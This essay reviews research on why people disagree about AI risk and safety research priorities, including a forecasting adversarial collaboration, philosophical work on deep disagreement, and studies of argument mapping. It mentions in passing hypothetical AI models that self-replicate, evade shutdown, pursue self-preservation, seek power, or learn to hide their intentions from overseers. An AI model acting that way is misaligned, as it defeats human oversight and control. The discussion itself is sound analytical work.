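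The 2023 project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together on tests or questions that bear on their dispute. Its eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Most of the eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, and the Institute found them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. All 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

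Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

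Over the project, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Argument within the project seems to explain little of the change.

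Scholars often keep their main views after taking part in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### Misunderstanding and short-term expectations

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not understood each other, and they found moderate evidence against it. When a survey asked the concerned group and the sceptics for the best arguments on each side, each group's summary of the other's case closely matched the other's own. Listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding, and a few participants did complain that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, a good argument map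 would give its readers roughly this much understanding, and the participants kept disagreeing despite having it.

A second possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, the answer to some question that resolves by then should close much of the gap between them. The table lists questions that ranked high for one group or the other and gives each question's value as a share of the value of full knowledge.

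| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the AI risk at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will evaluators find that AI models can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will top superforecasters think a technology able to cause human extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
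| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0% | 2.43% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 0% | 2.04% |
| Will there be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept? | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Will world output grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070? | 0.02% | 8.93% |

These values are small. Most of the higher ones are high for only one group, and many of those questions have no value to the other. The concerned participants' best questions for 2030 were largely about alignment and the people who research it. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative.

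Several popular debate topics had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether American economic growth would average 4% or more, whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems, and whether four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models pursuing "instrumental" goals such as self-preservation. Both sides regarded instrumental goals as important, so that last question may have been badly worded. One concerned participant said such a result wouldn't be very difficult to demonstrate.

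Other events would be alarming but were too unlikely to matter much. If AI caused two disasters, the second far worse than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave those disasters only about a 0.25% chance. Sabien's test for a crux is whether the answer would change someone's mind, so it doesn't distinguish between an event this unlikely and one with an even chance of happening.

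Group averages can also hide what matters to individual members. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's own best question, the median value rose to 5.3% of full knowledge for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. People on the same side had different cruxes, which is a good reason to map individuals before groups.

Apart from the 2070 question about growth, each group's top crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants expected such a change to reflect new evidence, not because they would simply defer. If that is right, a sceptic would learn from the answer that something important had happened, but not what. The question therefore explains very little about why the sceptic is a sceptic now, so a question can have a high VOI and still be useless as a premise on a map.

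### The best shared crux

One question did noticeably better than the others at bringing the two sides closer to agreement. It was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". One of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

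Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability for a "yes" is about 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a narrowing from 22.7 points to 21.48, which they calculate by applying the 5.35%, a fall in the logarithmic measure, to the 22.7 points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7, a narrowing of one point. Either way, the result is modest for the best of several hundred ideas. The medians of the two whole groups moved about five points closer during the two-month project.

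Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the possibility that the evaluators find nothing, which would somewhat reassure Yael. The expected gap doesn't shrink at all when calculated with Yael's odds for the crux, and it shrinks to about 20.9 points with Blake's. Each could reasonably expect the other to be the one who changes their view after hearing the answer.

A "yes" would push this pair further apart. It would have a larger effect on the median sceptic, who would go from 0.1% to 1%, but the median forecast among the concerned would stay at 25%, leaving the two groups' medians 24 percentage points apart. Some concerned participants would take a "yes" as a sign that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. Others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem in time, or would expect governments to respond.

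To meet the question's terms, evaluators must conclude that models have all three abilities, either in real conditions or in a close simulation, so one escape from a test environment would not be enough. The terms are also open to dispute. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that evading deactivation could be much harder than the other two abilities for a model that needs specialised hardware, and that by human standards it would take a team of engineers. A sceptic in the project had the opposite worry, that models might pass in a "Yes, but only barely" form that endangered no one. Two people could therefore accept the same verdict in 2030 and each have a fair reason to ignore it. The study's forecasts date from 2023, so they can't show whether later events have changed either side's views.

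An impressive achievement by AI need not bear much on the risk. Another question in the set was whether an AI system would solve one of a handful of famous mathematical problems by 2030, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%. By their own forecasts, a "yes" would not change either side's view of the risk much. The question had no value for the median sceptic and was worth 0.29% of full knowledge to the median concerned participant.

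### Disagreements that 2030 will not settle

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more support for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations for the longer term. Both groups expected AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains to exist by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But their median estimates of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

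They also came close on the chance that AI would eventually do severe harm. The organisers asked about a group of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics put most of it after 2200. A map with "AI is very dangerous" at the top could have hidden that much of the dispute was about when the harm would happen.

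The question about displacement is somewhat ambiguous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether people would count as displaced if they deferred to AI advisers that really represented their interests, or gradually turned themselves into artificial minds. Part of the 405-year gap could come from different interpretations of the question.

The fourth explanation was that the groups differed in worldview, meaning their habits of judgement about much more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely turn out right, and they wanted demonstrations. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something without precedent. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed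 about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics it was that AI would kill everyone, and for the concerned group it was that people would go on living safely alongside something cleverer than themselves.

One participant, under the alias Teshi, described the difference between sceptics and concerned people. Sceptics list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities, and get a small number. Concerned people do the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and also get a small number. Teshi called these habits "default-success" and "default-failure". This matters for argument maps because both sides can calculate correctly from their co-premises and still differ in which claim they put at the top of the tree, and that choice doesn't appear among the premises of either tree.

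Rosenberg and colleagues offer these as observations from the discussions and say that a detailed analysis was beyond the project. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either worldview is. It does suggest that deep disagreement, the subject of the third view, may persist after a careful attempt to resolve it with forecasts.

### How far to trust the numbers

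The wording and format of a question can greatly change the answer. In a survey the Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among respondents who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

Something similar happened in the adversarial collaboration. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that the pair of escalating disasters would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After the group later spent about an hour on essentially the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. Since the same event raised the estimate in one round and lowered it after longer thought, these forecasts are not a secure basis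 for calculating a VOI to several decimal places.

A supporter of forecasting can reply that the ranking of questions may be reliable even if the figures aren't. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new samples of eleven from each group and recalculating the ranks. The questions about economic growth and about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group almost every time, but most of the sceptics' ranking was hard to distinguish from noise. The study therefore supports claims about a few leading questions and little about the rest, though this is still more than a diagram without numbers can support.

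A more awkward problem is that p₁ is also a prediction about one's own reaction. The case for forecasting began with the complaint that people misjudge what would change their minds, and asking them for a percentage doesn't fix this. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet within weeks three of them had lowered those estimates because of the political response to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the two seem inconsistent. The inconsistency was noticeable only because people had written down numbers. If they had just said that policy wasn't their crux, they could have gone on believing it. By 2030 most of the questions will have answers, and the Institute could compare each person's predicted update with their actual one.

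2030 may also be too soon. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%, so any near-term question will seem to have little effect on that person's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about each question separately. Several surprises together might move someone much further than any one of them, or hardly any further if they all reflected the same change. The small effects therefore don't show that the next few years will be uninformative.

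Another problem is that nobody can score forecasts about 2100 in time for the scores to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes asking top forecasters to predict one another's judgements, including how informative they find a question, which gives them a reason to think carefully now. But forecasters who share a blind spot could predict one another well and still be wrong about 2100.

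### From risk to research agendas

The participants forecast whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not which safety research should come first. People's answers to these two questions can be unrelated. Two people who both put the risk at 20% may want to fund different work, while someone at 1% and someone at 30% may agree that control research deserves the next grant.

Some of the concerned group's cruxes are close to the research agendas. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower their median forecast from 25% to 2%, though they gave it only a 5% chance. They also placed great weight on whether developers would build a capable language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and would have robust theoretical reasons why it never would. That would lower the median to 8%. One participant explained that it "would require very advanced interpretability", so the question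 mattered mainly because such a model would show how well researchers understood their models. The answers suggest that some concerned participants think understanding models properly would help a great deal. They don't show whether those participants would fund interpretability ahead of scalable oversight or control, because success might be too unlikely, or might come without extra money.

A conditional forecast can also combine an event's effects with what the event is evidence of. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants, when asked about the risk if some event happened, took into account everything else they could infer from the event. Strict AI laws might make people safer and also be a sign that something frightening had happened first, so a forecaster could approve of the laws and still raise their estimate of the risk on hearing that they had passed. Similarly, a breakthrough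 in interpretability by 2030 might be good news mainly because it meant that models had turned out to be easy to understand. Someone choosing between agendas needs to know what the research would *cause*, and a VOI based on this kind of forecast doesn't separate those effects from what the research's success would be evidence of.

A study of agendas would need a different conclusion at the top. It could ask each researcher how they would divide a fixed budget between interpretability, scalable oversight and control, and how they would divide it after a "yes" or a "no" to each candidate crux. One crux might be whether, by 2030, an interpretability tool will expose a hidden aim in a leading model that behavioural tests had missed. The study would then measure each crux by the expected change in this division. This would still rely on researchers' predictions of their own reactions, but those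 predictions would at least be about the decision they disagree over.

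## The view that the real disagreement lies beneath the stated premises

Supporters of the third view doubt that researchers know why they favour one agenda over another. An argument map depends on that knowledge, and so does asking researchers how they would divide a budget after each answer to a crux. A researcher may prefer control to interpretability because of commitments too basic to appear as premises, or may have chosen control first and found the arguments later. Two researchers may also rely on judgement that neither can put into words, or mean different things by "alignment".

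### Deep disagreement

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, the philosopher Fogelin (2005) imagines two people arguing about the order of their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can settle this by giving reasons because they already agree on many things that neither mentions, such as where the shops are and that nobody wants rotten fish. Fogelin calls this a "normal" exchange, which requires shared beliefs and preferences and a shared way of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up, but there is little point in arguing with someone who rejects record books altogether.

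In a *deep disagreement*, the two sides dispute the background itself. Both may be calm, unbiased, consistent and careful, accept the same facts, and still disagree. One of Fogelin's examples is racial quotas. Opponents call them unfair to individuals, because some people who benefit never suffered from discrimination and some who lose out never gained from it. Supporters reply that the white majority wronged black people as a group, so the group has a claim. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still differ over whether groups can have moral claims at all, which Fogelin sees no way to settle.

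He also considers the remedy a mapmaker would suggest, which is to write down the hidden commitments and discuss them directly. He thinks this fails because the commitments are parts of larger systems. The claim that a fetus is a person, for instance, may rest on a whole religious tradition whose beliefs and practices support one another. An argument map would represent this badly, because its lines of support would have to run in circles.

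Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replied that people on both sides of these debates obviously do argue, sometimes very well. He thought that shared beliefs mostly result from argument, and that people don't need to have them all at the start. Each side can expose weaknesses in the other's position and discover some in its own, and they may reach a temporary compromise. Lugg agreed that nobody could settle the dispute about quotas at the time, but thought people might well settle it later.

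In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman proposes a different way to resolve a disagreement, which is to suspend judgement. If two fans disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and two equally trusted encyclopedias name different winners, both fans should suspend judgement until someone finds a reason to distrust one of the encyclopedias. They would then no longer disagree, although the question would still be open. Feldman thinks this may also be the rational response to the question of whether groups have moral claims. Suspending judgement is less helpful for choosing between research agendas, since a funder who does so still has to spend the money on something.

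The philosophers Dale Turner and Larry Wright argue that Fogelin conflates the claim that argument can't resolve some disputes with the much stronger claim that no rational process can. Two safety researchers might fail to persuade each other in a seminar but come to agree after a year of working on each other's projects. That would be evidence against the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

It isn't obvious that alignment researchers disagree deeply in Fogelin's sense. If they do, the disagreement is more likely to be about evidence than about values, since hardly any of them dispute that human extinction would be bad. Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, finds that the theory that deep disagreements concern basic principles about what to believe and why does better on his criteria than the theory that they concern propositions nobody normally doubts. Researchers do differ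 over how far to trust a theoretical argument about AI systems that nobody has built, much as the sceptics and the concerned participants did in the forecasting study. But most of them give some weight to both such arguments and experiments, so they have more in common than a physicist and someone who consults an oracle, one of the cases Fogelin borrows from Wittgenstein.

### Reasons that come after the conclusion

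The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people reach most conclusions by intuition and produce reasons afterwards, to justify themselves and persuade others. They also argue that people judge other people's reasons much more strictly than their own. Someone thinking alone therefore tends to gather support for an opinion they already hold, while a group that argues can do considerably better.

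If this is true of alignment researchers, refuting a relevant and sincerely held premise on a map could still leave their conclusions unchanged. A researcher who trained in interpretability, has published on it and enjoys it has reasons to favour it that would never appear on the map. After losing one supporting premise, this person would soon find another. But that alone wouldn't prove rationalisation, because someone with several co-cruxes can also lose one and still have good reasons to keep the conclusion.

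Where a reason came from does not determine whether it is good. An outsider choosing between two grant applications can use a map of the applicants' reasons even if both applicants made up their minds years ago. Mercier and Sperber's theory is therefore a bigger problem for anyone trying to find the researchers' own cruxes than for Joyce, whose maps are meant for onlookers.

### One word for several goals

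Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, an opinion paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that researchers use the term "AI alignment" for goals that can conflict. To sort out the uses, they ask what a researcher wants to align and what it should be aligned with. They discuss three answers:

- *Task reliability.* The system's behaviour should match what its developers or users want. A model that misreads instructions or invents facts is misaligned.
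- *Social judiciousness.* AI systems should not create or worsen harmful social trends in the settings where people use them. A recommender system can do exactly what its owner wants and still be misaligned, because it makes people addicted.
- *Takeover avoidance.* The goals of future, very capable systems should not lead them to take control away from people.

Work that stops models from making things up makes them more reliable and probably reduces misinformation, so it counts as progress under the first two ideals. Someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes models more competent, and that a competent model with bad aims is better at deceiving its overseers. Similarly, if developers trained a model until its written reasoning contained nothing objectionable, they would get the behaviour they wanted but might also teach the model to hide its intentions.

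Jha and colleagues argue that such conflicts could happen but don't measure how often they do, though they suggest studying whether work to stop models inventing facts also improves the abilities a scheming model would need. They accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once. They also claim that no single ideal could unify the three, because work that advances one can set back another. That doesn't follow, since a drug can lower someone's blood pressure and damage their kidneys, and both effects matter to the single goal of health.

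Another argument from Jha and colleagues suggests that maps could handle part of this problem. Almost nobody wants AI to take over, so they infer that researchers who give priority to another ideal must find a takeover implausible. That inference is too strong, since some of these researchers may think a takeover is possible but see nothing useful to do about it. Either way, the researchers disagree about a claim about the world, which a mapmaker can put in a box. But it is hard to notice that this claim is missing from the map when two researchers both write "this advances alignment", because they seem to agree.

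This kind of confusion could affect the choice between the three agendas. Control deals almost entirely with takeover and similar harms, while scalable oversight would also make models more reliable at everyday work, which companies want anyway. Two people could rank these agendas differently while agreeing about what each would achieve.

### Judgement that is hard to put into words

Scientists often describe the ability to pick good projects as "taste", and they tend to learn it by working with people who have it. If alignment researchers choose between agendas by taste, their stated premises will be a poor guide to their judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models could predict experts' preferences between safety research proposals. This first required finding out how much the experts agreed with one another.

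Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 short proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to 45 questions, most of them based on real project proposals in areas such as control and scalable oversight. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals on their own, then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair they had not talked to, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

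| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as chance would predict, and discussion didn't help. They did clearly better only when they reported strong confidence after the discussion, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. In these cases the discussion seems to have helped, since averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave only 57%, but the 83% comes from fewer than twenty pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues put expert agreement at 77% for the final benchmark of 92 pairs, but they had selected those pairs for strong confidence and a large gap in scores, so quoting the 77% alone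 would greatly overstate how much the experts agreed.

Low agreement does not by itself show that the researchers were relying on something they couldn't express. They may have disagreed because the three proposals that a model wrote for the same question were about equally good, or because they judged some topics outside their own specialities.

Recordings of the discussions give a better idea of why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. Many of these causes are easy to state once a colleague asks. But a transcript contains only the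 reasons people managed to say aloud, so this method would miss most tacit judgement even if it were common.

In one discussion, a researcher favoured a project to check whether jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, leave traces that developers could detect, because it seemed a simple and basic first step. The other researcher found it unoriginal and preferred a different project. Both explained their reasons clearly, but their rankings stayed essentially the same. An argument map could include one box for simplicity and another for originality, but it wouldn't show why each researcher cared more about one than the other.

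### What podcast guests left unsaid

Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for unstated premises on a much larger scale in *Why They Disagree* (first released in 2025, revised in September 2026). They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI between 2018 and March 2026. Two models worked separately on summaries of each guest's views, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, each with its reasoning and implicit premises.

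Each premise belongs to one of five types:

- *Factual*: what is or was the case. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures.
- *Forecast*: what will happen. LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually.
- *Causal*: what leads to what. He argued that if some AI systems went rogue, people could use good ones against them.
- *Definitional*: what a term means or includes. The investor Marc Andreessen classed claims that nobody can test as religious speculation, not science.
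- *Evaluative*: what is good, bad or desirable. For Andreessen, extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

The arguments for 76% of the conclusions needed at least one implicit premise. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual claims and forecasts, but left about 40% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements unstated. This is good evidence for part of the third view, because a map limited to what people said would have left out a large share of their values and definitions.

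To find real conflicts, Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and had the models judge whether one person could hold both. The models found 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%) incompatible on existential risk, compared with 37% on jobs. On AI's effects on human relationships, they found only 26% incompatible, so most of the apparent opponents in that debate weren't contradicting each other.

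The models next looked for *divergences*, places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is *derivative* if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and otherwise it is a *root*. LeCun's argument that people can manage catastrophic risks diverges in seven places from an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models labelled three of the seven as roots:

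- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can good AI systems make the failures of rogue ones recoverable?
- Does the history of successful countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

They labelled the other four, including whether step-by-step improvement can make AI safe, as derived from the question about gradual progress. This is doubtful, because Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. He could accept that superintelligence will arrive slowly and still think such reliability impossible. The other two roots may not be independent either, since in both, a claim of LeCun's conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

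Across the pairs that conflicted over existential risk, causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots on average, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and value judgements 11%. Forecasts were especially divisive, since they made up only about 11% of the premises in those arguments. In the debate about jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the roots. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships, but Koçak and colleagues had too small a sample there to be confident of the difference.

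If these results are right, the guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly over claims that a mapmaker could write down and a forecaster could sometimes turn into questions. This is evidence against the idea that the debate is really a hidden clash of values, and weaker evidence against the rest of the third view.

One reason is that people checked only part of the work. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. They compared the chains with the summaries, which models had also written, and nobody similarly checked the divergences or the roots. For existential risk, the two models that worked separately both matched the final decision about roots and derivatives in 72.5% of cases.

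The method could also miss the kind of deep disagreement that seems most likely among alignment researchers. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence. For example, one of Andreessen's two premises counts as a definition and the other as a value judgement, but both are standards of evidence. Someone who rejects them might disagree with him about almost everything that follows.

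The study also covers only expressed reasoning, which Koçak and colleagues say may differ from the reasoning that led a speaker to an opinion. The models filled gaps by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent. If a guest had reached a conclusion by instinct and made up an argument on the spot, the models would still have produced a tidy chain of premises. Pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones, which is a small hint that the audience influenced the arguments. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length.

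### Questions that would separate the three views

The three views lead to different expectations about four questions of fact.

1. *Do researchers' conclusions depend on premises they can state?* People who favour maps or forecasts need the answer to be mostly yes. On the third view, a researcher who gives up a stated premise will usually keep the conclusion, and will be unable to say in advance what would change it.

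2. *Does mapping work better than the same effort spent on prose or conversation?* If the diagram itself is what exposes a crux, people who draw one should find more cruxes than people who spend the same hours writing or talking. A comparison with people who do nothing extra can't show this. The confident researchers in the TASTE study came to agree more after a conversation, without a diagram.

3. *Do independent mappers agree?* If two careful people map the same dispute and put the crux in different places, at least one of the maps says more about its maker than about the dispute. In the podcast study, the two models both found the same conflict about 74% of the time on existential risk, and put it in exactly the same place about 60% of the time. They were following the same detailed instructions, so people working without any might well agree less.

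4. *Does answering a crux move people?* On the mapping view, two researchers should move closer together when they learn the answer to their double crux. Forecasters would add that each should move by roughly the amount they predicted. On the third view, both are likely to reinterpret the answer or find another reason for what they already thought.

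## Does mapping improve reasoning? Evidence from classrooms and laboratories

Most experiments on argument maps have used students, and most have measured the results with a critical thinking test. These experiments can help show whether mapping an argument helps more than spending the same time on prose or conversation. Other researchers have checked whether people who map the same text produce the same map.

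### The baseline for any course

Courses in critical thinking seem to help a little, with or without maps. In 2008, the education researcher Philip Abrami and his colleagues analyzed 117 studies and, according to van Gelder, found an average effect of 0.34. Their 2015 analysis excluded weaker studies and found an average effect of 0.30 in the remaining 341, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*.

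Each of these figures is an *effect size*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points and trained students score 3 points more than untrained ones on average, the effect size is 0.3. A randomly chosen trained student would then outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

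Some methods did much better than the average. Teaching that combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring, none of which requires a diagram, had an effect size of 0.57, though only 19 studies had tried all three together.

### Courses built around maps

Van Gelder pooled 26 studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses that taught critical thinking through argument maps. Students took a test at the start and end of the course, and their average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations. In the 15 most intensive courses, the average gain was 0.85.

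These gains are measured against the students' own earlier scores, so they include whatever the students would have learned anyway. A separate analysis put the gain from a semester at university at about 0.11, so van Gelder credits the mapping courses with roughly 0.6. That is twice Abrami's average for critical-thinking teaching in general, but almost the same as the 0.57 for problems, discussion and mentoring combined, all of which good mapping courses usually include.

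The size of the gain also depends on the test. Many of these studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the test's two versions share questions that are identical or trivially altered, so students may do better the second time partly because they remember the first. In some recent studies, students also took the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the effects there were three times smaller.

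Cullen and colleagues' own study, which used the LSAT, is probably the best evidence for mapping courses. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in groups of fifteen. They mapped arguments from philosophy papers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", working in twos and threes in class and on problem sets at home. The comparison group was 56 other first-years who took ordinary Princeton courses, recruited mainly from students who had wanted a place in the seminar but didn't get one.

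Both groups took the LSAT section twice, 85 days apart. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time and the others about 0.5 more, which gives an effect size of 0.71. The seminar students had started with lower scores, and students with low scores tended to improve more. After Cullen and colleagues adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage was 1.5 questions. A grader also marked 15 essays from the seminar and 44 from a philosophy lecture course, without knowing which students had taken the seminar. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, and the largest difference was in how well the students understood the arguments.

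The students weren't assigned at random, so those who got into the seminar may have differed from the rest in ways the study missed. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull reanalysed the data in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, comparing students with similar backgrounds and test scores, and still found an advantage of 1.4 to 1.7 questions. But they calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result if it made some students 1.6 times as likely as similar students to take the seminar. They suggest, for example, that students who feel weak at logical reasoning might be keener to enrol and also have more to gain.

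### The practice confound

Even if the seminar caused the whole improvement, some or all of it may have come from parts of the course other than the maps. Cullen and colleagues designed the course so that students would spend at least ten hours a week analysing arguments. Three instructors went round the room helping fifteen students, who also received detailed written comments every week. The comparison group had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the maps from that of everything else. Students who had spent the same hours writing out the arguments in prose, with the same feedback, might have done just as well.

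Some teachers who tried argument mapping elsewhere got weaker results than the Melbourne group. In a 2006 post, van Gelder replied that they had used the maps without an essential part of the method, lots of practice with mapping software. He called practice the "first and most important" ingredient, so in his view they had not tested the Melbourne method.

The complaint about the replications is fair, but it weakens the case for maps. If students who draw maps gain little without a lot of practice, maps aren't enough by themselves. If practice causes most of the gain, students might keep much of it without maps. Van Gelder claims more specifically that an hour of practice with maps improves reasoning more than an hour with prose. To test this, researchers would have to hold the practice constant and change only the format. When van Gelder reviewed the field in 2015, nobody had done so in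 a large randomised trial.

The reply also makes the method hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any weak result on too little practice unless the researchers said in advance how much is enough. Van Gelder did find larger gains in more intensive courses, but he counted a course as highly intensive when mapping was its main activity, the students had lots of homework and the instructors were skilled. Any of these could explain the larger gains.

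### Maps compared with text and outlines

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011), psychologists at Galway, came closer to the right comparison in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*. They divided 81 psychology students into three groups. One learned critical thinking through argument maps, and another through hierarchical outlines, which arrange statements by level as lines of text, like the indented list of reasons for drinking milk. The third had no training. After eight weeks, the map group beat the untrained group on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outline group beat it on analysis and inductive reasoning. The map and outline groups didn't differ significantly on any measure.

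With about 27 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for maps. It still counts against the idea that the diagram is what matters most. A supporter of mapping could reply that an outline showing which reasons support which claims is a map in another format. ​

If so, the benefit comes from writing out the structure, and the boxes and arrows may be optional.

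*The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that the map group outperformed the untrained group only in inductive reasoning. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) found that 74 students gained more from an online mapping course than from no instruction, but this comparison has the same weakness as the Princeton comparison.

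The Galway group also tested how well people remember an argument. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) took its first topic from Horn's charts on whether computers can think. The table gives average scores for arguments of 30 statements.

| Task | Text | Outline | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about thinking computers in a lecture hall, then recall reasons and objections (out of 28) | 5.8 | – | 8.0 |
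| Same students: say whether each statement is for or against the main claim (out of 12) | 7.1 | – | 6.6 |
| Read about the causes of aggression, then recall (out of 24) | 7.8 | – | 10.8 |
| Same topic, a week later (out of 24) | 6.3 | – | 7.6 |
| Summarise a text on gun rights, or complete an outline or map of it, then recall (out of 24) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

Maps clearly helped students remember an argument straight after reading it. A week later, the difference between maps and text was no longer significant. In the last experiment, the map group also scored nearly half a standard deviation higher than the outline group, but Dwyer and colleagues found no reliable difference after adjusting for verbal and spatial ability.

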